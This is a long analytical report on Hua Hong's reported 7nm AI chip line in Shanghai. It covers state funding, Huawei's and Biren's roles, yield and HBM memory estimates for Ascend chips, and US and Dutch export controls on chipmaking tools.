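Investors treated the March report as good news for the listed company anyway. According to *Hua Hong shares jump on report of 7 nm AI chip production*, an item on the financial site AllMind, the shares rose 5.3 per cent in Hong Kong and 2.1 per cent in Shanghai. Investors may have hoped that the group would one day sell the advanced business to the listed company, as it was doing with Huali Microelectronics. The listed company may also already have a small stake in the advanced business, since one of its subsidiaries held 2.5 per cent of Huali Microelectronics at the time of the split and so received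 the same share of the new company. The rise is not evidence about who pays for the 7nm line.

### Who pays for the line

Nobody has published a budget for the 7nm line or a list of its funders. The best evidence of who is funding it is the money that state investors put into Huali Microelectronics while that company still owned Huali Integrated Circuit.

The filings give only the owners' percentages after the two latest rounds of investment, but the amounts follow from them. A subsidiary of the listed company held 1.4 billion yuan of Huali Microelectronics' registered capital (the amount that owners commit to a company in return for their shares) and added nothing in either round. The total is therefore 1.4 billion yuan divided by the subsidiary's share:

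after November 2023: 1.4 / 0.0493 = about 28.4 billion yuan

after April 2025: 1.4 / 0.0250 = about 56.0 billion yuan

The Shanghai fund's stake also stayed the same size and gives the same totals. Huali Microelectronics' registered capital therefore almost doubled in April 2025, rising by about 27.6 billion yuan, or roughly $4 billion. Hua Hong Group contributed around 20.3 billion yuan of that. Guotou Xiandao, a chip fund that Shanghai state companies and other investors set up in 2024, contributed about 4.5 billion. Big Fund II, the national chip investment fund, whose largest shareholder is the finance ministry, contributed about 2.8 billion. Huawei was not among the investors.

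This was the latest of several large rounds, and two earlier ones came at about the same time as a move to more advanced chips:

| Date | Registered capital, billion yuan | Main investors in that round | Manufacturing step at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 6.6 | Shanghai Alliance Investment, a city investment company | Huali Microelectronics starts with 65nm logic chips, then an advanced process |
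| December 2016 | 21.9 | Shanghai's chip fund and Shanghai Alliance Investment | Huali Integrated Circuit founded that August |
| November 2023 | About 28.4 | Hua Hong Group and Big Fund II | None known |
| April 2025 | About 56.0 | Hua Hong Group, Guotou Xiandao and Big Fund II | Reported start of 7nm research at Fab 6 |

The pattern suggests that Shanghai has paid for each new generation of the group's logic chips, and 7nm may be the next. Most of the capital seems to have gone to the advanced side. After the split in August 2025, Huali Microelectronics kept only 2 billion yuan of its registered capital, less than 4 per cent, so the new company presumably received the rest.

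However, the filings do not link the April 2025 money to 7nm. The group could have spent it on more 28nm and 22nm production, new buildings or old debts, and some of the contribution may not have been cash. The amount is more than five times the rough $730 million estimate for a first line of 3,000 wafers a month, so either the investors intended to fund a much larger expansion or most of the money was for something else.

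Still, the April 2025 round shows that the group's advanced business could pay for a small 7nm line without Huawei. It also suggests that Shanghai is the main backer and Beijing a smaller one. Big Fund II owned only about 10 per cent of Huali Microelectronics at the time of the split. Huawei may be contributing in ways that would not appear in a list of shareholders, such as by lending engineers, buying test wafers or paying in advance for chips.

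### Biren

If the line is meant to serve the whole industry, companies that compete with Huawei should be able to use it. Biren is the only reported example. Its first graphics processor, the 2022 BR100, used TSMC's 7nm process. Biren lost access to TSMC when the US blacklisted it in October 2023, and has depended on Chinese foundries since. According to the TMTPost column, SMIC serves start-ups like Biren last.

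Biren listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave it more money to spend on new designs. In March, one source told Reuters about Biren's tape-out at Hua Hong. If the work went to plan, Biren should have had its first chips by the summer, but neither company has announced a result. Their silence could mean that the prototype failed, or that it worked and Biren wanted to keep this from its competitors and US officials.

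A foundry customer hands over the complete layout of its chip, and the two companies' engineers discuss its faults. If Huawei ran the line, Biren would be revealing its next product to its largest domestic competitor. Some foundries reportedly hesitated to use SiCarrier's machines for a similar reason. Biren's willingness to send a design suggests it trusts Hua Hong to keep its information from Huawei's engineers, even though those engineers are reportedly helping to develop the process.

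But Biren may have had no better option. A company at the back of SMIC's queue might accept some risk to its secrets in return for any 7nm supply. A tape-out also uses very little of the foundry's capacity. Foundries often put prototypes from several customers on the same wafers to share the cost of the masks, and a few dozen wafers are enough for months of testing. Hua Hong could use Biren's prototype to find faults in its process and still give almost all of its later production to Huawei.

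### Does Huawei lead the project?

Huawei's influence is most likely to come from its technical knowledge. Fab 6's published processes, 28nm and 22nm, use flat transistors. At 7nm, the current flows through a thin upright fin, and the electrode that switches it wraps around three sides of the fin. Hua Hong would have had to learn to make these fins and to do much more multiple patterning at the same time. SMIC began volume production with fin transistors at 14nm in late 2019 and was shipping a 7nm bitcoin-mining chip by about July 2021, less than two years later, according to a TechInsights teardown published in 2022. Hua Hong has not announced volume production at 14nm, yet it reportedly went from starting 7nm research to making a customer's prototype in at most 15 months.

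Such speed would be surprising without outside help, though the group may have done earlier, unpublicised work on fin transistors. It has used outside help before. Huali Microelectronics began in 2010 with a 65nm process from IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and later built one of its memory processes on technology from the American company Cypress. Huawei is the most obvious source this time, since it knows SMIC's process well. The government could also have asked SMIC to help, but no source has reported that.

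Reuters' sources gave Huawei a prominent role but did not say it led the project. Three said Huawei was collaborating on the process, while only one mentioned Biren, but the sources described Hua Hong as the company that had developed the technology. Huawei also has no known formal control. Before the purchase, Hua Hong Group chose five of Huali Microelectronics' nine directors, two state-backed funds chose three, and the ninth represented the employees. Company A's board is not public, but Hua Hong Group controls that company too.

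Huawei could still lead the technical work on the government's behalf. It already has a similar role in the national project to build an extreme-ultraviolet machine, where it coordinates companies and institutes it does not own. In that case the state would own and pay for the line, and officials might insist on access for companies such as Biren in return for public money.

How Hua Hong allocates its first production wafers will be better evidence than a single prototype. A foundry meant for the whole industry should give several designers regular capacity even while Huawei wants more. If Huawei takes nearly all the capacity, the line will in practice be another Huawei supplier, and state ownership will matter less. A large share for Huawei in the first year would fit either view, since a new line needs at least one big customer and smaller designers may wait until Huawei has shown that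 the process works.

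## How many AI chips the line could add, and whether memory is the tighter limit

A line processing 3,000 wafers a month would be small compared with SMIC's, but if Hua Hong matched the yields that analysts attribute to SMIC, it would provide processor dies for roughly a million Ascend 950s a year. That is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total AI chip output in 2026. A new line's yields will probably be much lower at first, though. Each chip also needs memory, which Huawei seems to find harder to get than wafers. If so, extra wafers would add few finished chips, and a wafer shortage would be a much weaker explanation for the collaboration.

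### From wafers to finished chips

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is about

dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge.

The Ascend 910B's processor die measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or about 665 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware. By calculation, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, or 143 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies.

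The yield formula used earlier, e^(−A × D), gives the share of those dies that work. Both the 910C and the 950 need two dies. SemiAnalysis used the same ratio when it calculated that Huawei's 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs. The defect densities below are illustrative, and the output is for 3,000 wafers a month:

| Defects per square centimetre | Working 910C dies | 910Cs a month | Working 950 dies | 950s a month |
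|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 95,000 (39%) | 48,000 | 246,000 (57%) | 123,000 |
| 0.20 | 64,000 (26%) | 32,000 | 193,000 (45%) | 97,000 |
| 0.30 | 33,000 (14%) | 16,000 | 130,000 (30%) | 65,000 |

Huawei's switch to smaller dies helps most when defect density is high. At 0.14 defects per square centimeter, the same number of wafers yields 2.6 times as many 950s as 910Cs, and at 0.30 it yields about four times as many.

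Some chips also fail after the dies leave the foundry. If 80 per cent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the middle row of the table comes to about 930,000 finished 950s a year.

### Published estimates of SMIC's yield

Published yields can replace the invented defect densities, but they differ. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 per cent for the 910C, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent. TrendForce's summary of the same newspaper's reporting put the yield a year earlier at 20 per cent. In a note quoted by Wccftech, the bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's 2025 yield at about 30 per cent.

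Epoch AI's illustration for 2026 assumes that 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre Kirin phone processor dies work. At the same defect density, the formula implies a yield of 18 per cent for a 665-square-millimetre die.

The next table treats each figure as the yield of a 665-square-millimetre die, converts it to a defect density and applies that to the Ascend 950. The last column allows for the 20 per cent loss in packaging.

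| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Basis | Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 950 die | 950s a year from 3,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Epoch AI's phone-chip illustration, 2026 | 0.26 | 35% | 730,000 |
| 20% | Financial Times, for early 2024 | 0.24 | 38% | 780,000 |
| 30% | Mizuho, 2025 | 0.18 | 48% | 1,000,000 |
| 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 0.14 | 58% | 1,190,000 |
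| 60% | Huawei's target in 2025 | 0.08 | 74% | 1,520,000 |

Some of the disagreement reflects progress, since the Financial Times figures of 20 and 40 per cent are a year apart. Some sources may also have reported the share of dies that work, and others the share that become working chips after packaging. If 40 per cent was the yield after packaging and a fifth of the packages failed, half the dies must have worked.

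Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted the 20 per cent yield reported for the 910B because making the chip at that yield would be unprofitable, and was unsure that the original reporter had understood the number. The later Financial Times report weakens that objection. It said the Ascend line became profitable only as its yield approached 40 per cent, so Huawei had apparently been willing to make the chips at a loss.

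Yield figures can also be confusing because a damaged die can still be worth selling. A supply-chain source told the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (November 2026), that chip companies generally sell chips that miss the top specification as lower versions. A yield that includes those chips will be much higher than one that counts only perfect dies. Another reason to doubt the 910C figures is that many of that chip's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose yields are better.

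The estimates for AI dies also predate the Ascend 950's N+3 process, whose finer wiring could raise the defect density above any value in the table. The Economic Observer's source said yields on advanced Chinese processes were close to ideal for small dies but would take time to improve for large AI dies.

The formula is a smaller source of error. It assumes defects fall evenly across the wafer, but real defects tend to cluster. With moderate clustering, a 40 per cent yield at 665 square millimetres corresponds to about 55 per cent at 400, instead of the formula's 58.

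### What Hua Hong might achieve at first

Hua Hong's 7nm yield is not public, but new lines usually start with much lower yields than established ones. Their engineers still have to find systematic faults, such as a pattern that never prints correctly, before they can work on defects caused by random particles.

If Hua Hong starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, roughly two to three times the level implied by most of the estimates for SMIC, about 14 per cent of the 950 dies would work. At 3,000 wafers a month, Huawei would get about 280,000 chips a year. With one defect per square centimetre, the yield would be under 2 per cent and the output below 40,000 chips. The line could therefore add between 3 and about 80 per cent to Huawei's present output, depending on the defect density, which nobody outside the companies knows.

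Output in the first year would be lower than these annual rates suggest. Wafers take about three months to process, so even if the line ran at its full 3,000 wafers from January 2027, the first dies would come out around April. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, Huawei could get at most about 700,000 950s from the line that year. Realistically, the number would be far lower, because foundries take time to fill a new line and Huawei would first have to adapt the chip to Hua Hong's process.

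### How much memory an Ascend needs

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory dies beside the processor and connecting them to it with thousands of fine wires. Faster access matters most when a language model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

Epoch AI's account of the current Ascend chips shows how differently they use memory:

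| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB a second | Eight HBM stacks |
| 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB a second | Probably similar to LPDDR, the memory in phones |
| 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 TB a second | Four HBM stacks |
| 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 4 TB a second | Four taller HBM stacks |

Both versions of the 950 use the same processor die, so Huawei can decide how many of each to make based on the memory it has. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the PR version to save its scarce HBM for the DT.

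### Where Huawei has found HBM

Huawei's main source of HBM so far has been a stockpile from South Korea. SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese companies obtained 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in December 2024, after the US announced controls on HBM but before companies had to comply.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks left from the stockpile for 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those working chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and making them would have used 7.6 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining stacks would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another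 150,000 910Cs.

This gives Epoch AI the following estimate for 2026:

| Source of memory | Chips it could support |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 950PRs |
| Stockpile, including the part saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 910Cs |
| HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 950DTs |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs |

The last two rows are the least certain. Epoch AI's estimate relies on SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, would increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. But in late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells HBM under its own name but, according to Downing, has not named the manufacturer. If CXMT and XMC supplied no HBM in 2026, Epoch AI's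 total would fall from 1.5 million chips to about 1.26 million.

CXMT is also struggling with the next generation of memory, HBM3E. According to a Reuters report of 28 October, summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

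Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI based its estimate of 80,000 chips on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors and an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. But a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now sells for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is nearly $170 a gigabyte. If the distributors charged close to that, the same revenue would represent much less memory, and Epoch AI's estimate would be too high.

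### Why memory looks like the tighter limit

Huawei's own behaviour is the best evidence that memory is the tighter limit. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei would gain nothing from customers bringing their own memory if it were short of processor dies. The report relies on anonymous sources, and both South Korean companies say they comply with the export rules.

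Prices are also consistent with memory being the tighter limit. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). At the broker's price, four HBM3E stacks would cost $16,000. Processor dies cost far less. If Huawei got 2.9 million dies for the roughly $500 million it spent on TSMC wafers, each cost about $170. Even if SMIC's dies cost five times as much, two would cost about $1,700.

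SemiAnalysis made the strongest case that memory is the tighter limit in September 2025. It estimated that CXMT could make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while SMIC could make enough processor dies for more than 5 million 910Cs. It also pointed out that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

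The HBM available in 2026 would be enough for the chips from only a small number of wafers. Making Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DTs would take about 1,000 wafers a month, assuming 0.2 defects per square centimetre and allowing for packaging losses. If a Hua Hong line processing 3,000 wafers a month reached the yield Mizuho gives for SMIC and made only 950DTs, it would need about 5 million HBM stacks a year, two and a half times what SemiAnalysis forecasts for CXMT in 2026.

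Memory will probably stay scarce for at least another year. SMIC's Zhao Haijun expects supply and demand for memory chips in general to balance only in mid or late 2028 (Che and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, or about a million Ascend 960s. If each 960 used twice as much processor silicon as a 950, a million of them would need about 6,500 wafers a month. SMIC could probably supply those wafers as well as Huawei's phone chips, even on the lower estimates of its capacity.

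### The reply that wafers are scarce too

Half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 use no HBM. SemiAnalysis had forecast that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, partly because it thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then built the 950PR with slower memory. The supply of that memory may also be improving. Ma reported in September that CXMT had put a new generation of memory technology into mass production and introduced two LPDDR chips with higher capacity. As long as customers will buy the 950PR, more processor dies can mean more AI chips without any HBM.

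Epoch AI's figures also can't show which part is scarcer, because they are based on the assumption that memory is the limit. Epoch AI estimates output by calculating how many chips the available memory could support. It acknowledges that its estimates of domestic output are upper bounds if packaging or processor dies run out first.

Forecasts of SMIC's output of AI dies differ widely. JP Morgan predicted in 2025 that Chinese factories would make 800,000 to 850,000 dies of about 700 square millimetres for Huawei in 2026, according to the technology site 3DTested. That is about 40 per cent of the silicon in Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. If JP Morgan was right, Huawei would need a large stock of older dies to reach 1.5 million chips, and a second foundry would be very useful.

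According to the same article, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would get more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave half its advanced output to Ascend and had a yield below 50 per cent. These figures are inconsistent. Half of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected would contain about 7.2 million 910B dies in a quarter, so nearly 70 per cent of them would have to work to reach 5 million. JP Morgan may be too pessimistic, but the highest forecasts for SMIC also deserve caution.

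Demand for wafers has also changed since SemiAnalysis wrote. It argued that SMIC had enough capacity partly because other Chinese companies, such as the phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo, would keep using TSMC. A US rule made this harder on 19 November 2026. The Economic Observer explains that foundries could previously accept Chinese designs at 16nm or below if they checked that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. New designs now need either an advance classification from the US government or a licence.

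Some designers of phone, car and networking chips are therefore considering Chinese foundries as a backup. Many of these chips use processes of 7nm or finer, and few need HBM, so they would increase demand for SMIC's wafers without making memory scarcer. US officials may still approve many of these chips, and moving a design takes months, so the effect should not appear before 2027.

James (2026) reported in August, in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, that SMIC can already charge more for its wafers. The Economic Observer quotes Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the industry publication ICTIME, as saying that Chinese foundries have allocated almost all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that real additions will come only in the second half. But Lin considers HBM the main bottleneck for AI chips, ahead of advanced manufacturing. Both can be scarce across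 the industry while memory is the tighter limit for Huawei, because Huawei gets its wafers before SMIC's smaller customers do.

Liang and Li's claim about SMIC's capacity is compatible with this too, since they did not rank it against memory.

### Packaging

Packaging is unlikely to be the main limit in 2026, but it affects how much Huawei gets from its scarce memory. A packaging company places the processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring. According to an analyst cited by TrendForce, the 910C consists of two such assemblies joined on an ordinary organic base, which is simpler than Nvidia's approach.

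The Economic Observer found less pressure on packaging than on memory or wafers. JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, raised its 2026 investment plan from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly to expand advanced packaging.

Future Ascend chips will be harder to package, and a failure in a larger package wastes more dies and memory. If Huawei's packaging partners could raise the share of working packages from 80 to 90 per cent, Huawei would get 12.5 per cent more chips from the same memory. That would add 40,000 chips to the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate without using more wafers.

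### What a second foundry is worth

If wafer supply limits Huawei's AI chip output, Hua Hong's line could be one of Huawei's most valuable projects. The line would add about 19 per cent to Huawei's estimated 2026 output at an early-stage defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre, and more than 50 per cent at yields like SMIC's. Its value would then depend mostly on how fast Hua Hong could improve its yields, so Huawei would have good reason to send its best process engineers there.

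If HBM is the limit, the same line would add almost no 950DTs. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC was already making more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could finish. Huawei could use the line's wafers for 950PRs or phone chips, or store the dies until it found memory for them, but stored dies lose value quickly when Huawei introduces a new generation every year.

Hua Hong could help with development even if memory is scarce. Zhao said in November that SMIC had slowed work on engineering and research wafers to make room for urgent orders, according to the Economic Observer. Huawei could do some of that work at Fab 6.

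Delivery times for the two versions of the Ascend 950 should show fairly clearly whether wafers or HBM is the tighter limit. Both versions use the same processor die, so a shortage of wafers should delay both, while a shortage of HBM should delay only the 950DT. If customers can get 950PRs promptly in early 2027 but have to wait for 950DTs or bring their own memory, HBM is the limit. Long waits for both would suggest that wafers are the limit, unless the 950PR's slower memory is also scarce. Prices are less reliable, because the cost of ordinary memory can raise the 950PR's price even when Huawei has plenty of dies.

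## Whether the line can get the foreign equipment it needs

A 7nm line needs machines that China still buys abroad, along with parts and service to keep them running. Hua Hong can probably start a small line with the machines it already has. Expanding it would be much harder, because the United States cut off some American tools in April 2026 and Congress is considering a law that could cut off Dutch and Japanese ones too.

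### The letters of April 2026

In the third week of April, the US Commerce Department wrote to at least a handful of equipment companies, telling them to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong sites, Fab 6 and a plant called 8a that the company's website does not list. Freifeld's sources believed the recipients included the three largest American toolmakers: Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make etching and deposition machines, and KLA, which makes inspection and measurement machines. The department declined to comment and has not published the letters, so the public doesn't know exactly which tools and materials they cover.

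US rules already required a licence to send American equipment to a Chinese plant that makes advanced logic chips (roughly 16nm and below). But that requirement depends partly on what the exporter knows about the plant, and Fab 6 officially made 28nm and 22nm chips. Once a company has received an is-informed letter, it needs a licence for the shipments the letter describes, whatever it believes the plant is making.

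The department can send such a letter without the long process of writing a rule, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. A toolmaker without one can keep relying on its own judgement of what Fab 6 makes. The department can also send and withdraw these letters quietly.

In 2022, the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA restricting exports to advanced Chinese plants, and to Nvidia and AMD restricting exports of AI chips. It turned those restrictions into general rules, starting that October. Freifeld reported that the Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always followed them with regulations.

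The Hua Hong letters still appear to be in force, as no public rule has replaced them in the seven months since. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says the United States has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chip tools since December 2024. The rule of 19 November 2026 on foreign foundries came later, but it concerns chips made for Chinese designers, not tools sold to Chinese factories.

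### How Hua Hong's position differs from SMIC's

No Hua Hong foundry company appears to be on the Entity List. Freifeld's article describes Huawei, but not Hua Hong, as blacklisted, and the letters would have added little if the operator of Fab 6 had already been listed. SMIC has been on the list since December 2020.

| | SMIC | Hua Hong Group |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Listed since December 2020 | Apparently not listed |
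| US tools for plants making advanced chips | Licence required and normally refused | The same, but Fab 6 was officially a 28nm and 22nm plant |
| US tools for older plants | Licence required; the 2020 listing allowed case-by-case decisions | Licence required only for certain advanced tools |
| Change in April 2026 | None reported | Companies that received letters must halt certain shipments to Fab 6 and 8a |

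Before April, Hua Hong could order many American machines with less paperwork and less risk of refusal than SMIC. The letters removed most of that advantage at the two sites named. They may also cover other sites, since Freifeld's sources said they were meant to stop shipments to "Huali" as well. If that means the legal entity Huali Microelectronics, the letters could affect Fab 5, which makes much older chips and has belonged to the listed company since September.

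The letters could also hurt Fab 6's existing business. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk, and the restrictions apply to the whole plant. By adding a 7nm line to a working 28nm factory, Hua Hong may have put the supply of American parts for both lines at risk.

### Was access to American tools a reason to choose Hua Hong?

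No source says that Huawei chose Hua Hong because Hua Hong could buy tools that SMIC could not. The closest evidence is Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, which reports that U.S. lawmakers wanted to stop Hua Hong, SMIC, Huawei and two memory makers from buying equipment for older plants and later moving it to advanced ones. The lawmakers were worried that the companies could do this, but the article gives no example of Hua Hong doing it.

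Hua Hong would have had time for such a plan. Research at Fab 6 reportedly began in 2025, which left four to sixteen months to order American tools for the project before the letters. Many etching, deposition and cleaning machines can be used for both 28nm and 7nm production, so an order for them from a 28nm plant would not have looked unusual.

SMIC had a similar opportunity, though, because it also runs large factories for older chips and could apply for licences to equip them. It has expanded its advanced production for years despite being on the Entity List. Hua Hong's cleaner legal status was therefore convenient for Huawei and the government, but probably not the main attraction. The letters also showed that Hua Hong could easily lose that status.

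### How much the letters hurt

Chris McGuire called the letters "overdue and welcome", but his warning about the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries is serious. Lam has a large factory in Malaysia, and Applied Materials has one in Singapore. US export rules cover goods made abroad only under certain conditions, for example if they contain enough American parts or depend on American technology. If the letters covered only shipments from the United States, Hua Hong could still order similar machines from Asia. Without the text, it is impossible to say whether the department also restricted shipments from overseas.

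Hua Hong could also turn to other suppliers, as Freifeld noted. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, and AMEC is strong in etching. KLA's machines would be harder to replace, because Chinese inspection tools are weak. Switching takes time even when the substitute is good, because engineers who have developed a process step on a Lam machine have to develop it again on a Tokyo Electron one, with new settings and new test wafers.

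The American companies object that they lose sales to foreign competitors. One of Freifeld's sources said US toolmakers and other suppliers could lose billions of dollars, especially if they were equipping a plant that was under construction or converting to more advanced chips. China accounts for about 35 per cent of recent quarterly revenue at Lam and 30 per cent at Applied Materials, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026).

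Losses of billions would imply a much bigger project than the first line. On the earlier rough estimate, capacity for 3,000 wafers a month costs about $730 million. If American companies would otherwise have received 40 per cent of that, they would lose about $290 million. A loss of $2 billion would correspond to a plant making about 20,000 wafers a month. The source may have been counting 8a, several years of orders or Fab 6's older lines, or may have exaggerated. But a large plant at 8a would be consistent with the roughly $4 billion that state investors put into the group's foundry business in April 2025.

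On the day of the report, shares fell 3.1 per cent at Lam, 4.7 per cent at KLA and 5.8 per cent at Applied Materials. Lam depends more on China than Applied Materials does, yet its shares fell less, so the falls are a poor measure of what Hua Hong's orders were worth.

Beijing's public response was mild. Morales reports in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker* that a foreign ministry spokesman said China hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing the following month, and neither government had much reason to escalate.

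### ASML's machines

ASML is not known to have received any of the April letters. Its immersion scanners matter more to a 7nm line than any other foreign machine. The Dutch government decides what ASML may sell, and in 2023 it restricted some of the company's deep-ultraviolet machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The first restrictions covered the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models. Since September 2024 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence for the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which it can still sell to Chinese plants that make less advanced chips.

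Hua Hong must already have immersion scanners at Fab 6, because factories normally need them for 28nm chips. Chinese press reports in May 2018 identified the first scanner to arrive there as an ASML NXT:1980Di. The number of scanners the plant has now is not public, nor is whether any of them are used for 7nm work.

A small line would not need many. Suppose a 7nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and a scanner averages 100 exposures an hour after allowing for stoppages. In a 30-day month, one scanner could make 72,000 exposures, so

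scanners needed = wafers a month × 40 / 72,000

The line would need two scanners (1.7, rounded up) for 3,000 wafers a month, six for 10,000, and twelve for 20,000. The assumptions are rough, but even with twice as many exposures, the line would need only four scanners at 3,000 wafers a month.

Hua Hong could therefore probably equip the first line by taking scanners from 28nm production, if their alignment is good enough. It would lose some 28nm sales, but the state may accept that. New scanners matter for a large expansion, especially at 8a, which presumably has no old machines to borrow. The American tools matter earlier, because a 28nm plant lacks some of the equipment a 7nm process needs. Fin transistors and multiple patterning require more deposition, etching and measurement steps, and the companies that reportedly received letters specialise in tools for these steps.

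### Why parts and service matter as much as new machines

Chip factories run their machines around the clock, and parts wear out. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. The Netherlands and Japan still allow this in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, even on machines the companies could no longer sell there. SMIC therefore gets service from ASML that it can't get from Lam, and Hua Hong can presumably get ASML's service too.

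Some experts think that advanced tools in China would stop working within a year if foreign service ended. ChinaTalk is more sceptical, because most of the service engineers are local. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire directly in China, and some engineers work for Chinese subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people at higher pay. A few specialists come from the Netherlands for difficult repairs and would be harder to replace.

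Replacement parts are the bigger problem. An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which engineers have to replace when it wears out. Most of these lasers come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts for many kinds of chip tool. ChinaTalk found that nobody really knows how well these alternatives would work. It expects China to manage better with etching and deposition tools than with lithography, where losing ASML's machines could set back advanced production for years.

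Hua Hong might keep a small line running longer than a large one. If it had ten scanners and needed only two for 7nm, it could take parts from some of the others, as airlines do with old aircraft. Hua Hong would gradually lose its 28nm business by doing this. It would also work only for parts that wear out at different rates in different machines, since a part that fails in every machine after the same number of hours would soon run out.

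Poor maintenance would affect 7nm chips before 28nm ones, because multiple patterning tolerates little misalignment. The line could lose much of its yield even while every machine was still running.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate in April 2026. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act to Level the Global Playing* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), a press release from one of the sponsors, describes the bill's aim as keeping China from getting tools it cannot build itself. The bill would give allied countries a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines, on the grounds that the machines contain American parts or rely on American technology.

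Whether the bill names Hua Hong depends on the version. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) includes "Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited" in its opening declaration among companies that warrant comprehensive controls. That is the publicly traded company, which almost certainly does not own Fab 6. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), does not name Hua Hong.

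| | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong | Listed company named in the opening declaration | Not named |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports to advanced plants, if allies do not act | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Servicing in those plants, if allies do not act | Licence required and refused | Licence required |
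| Expiry | Not specified | After five years |

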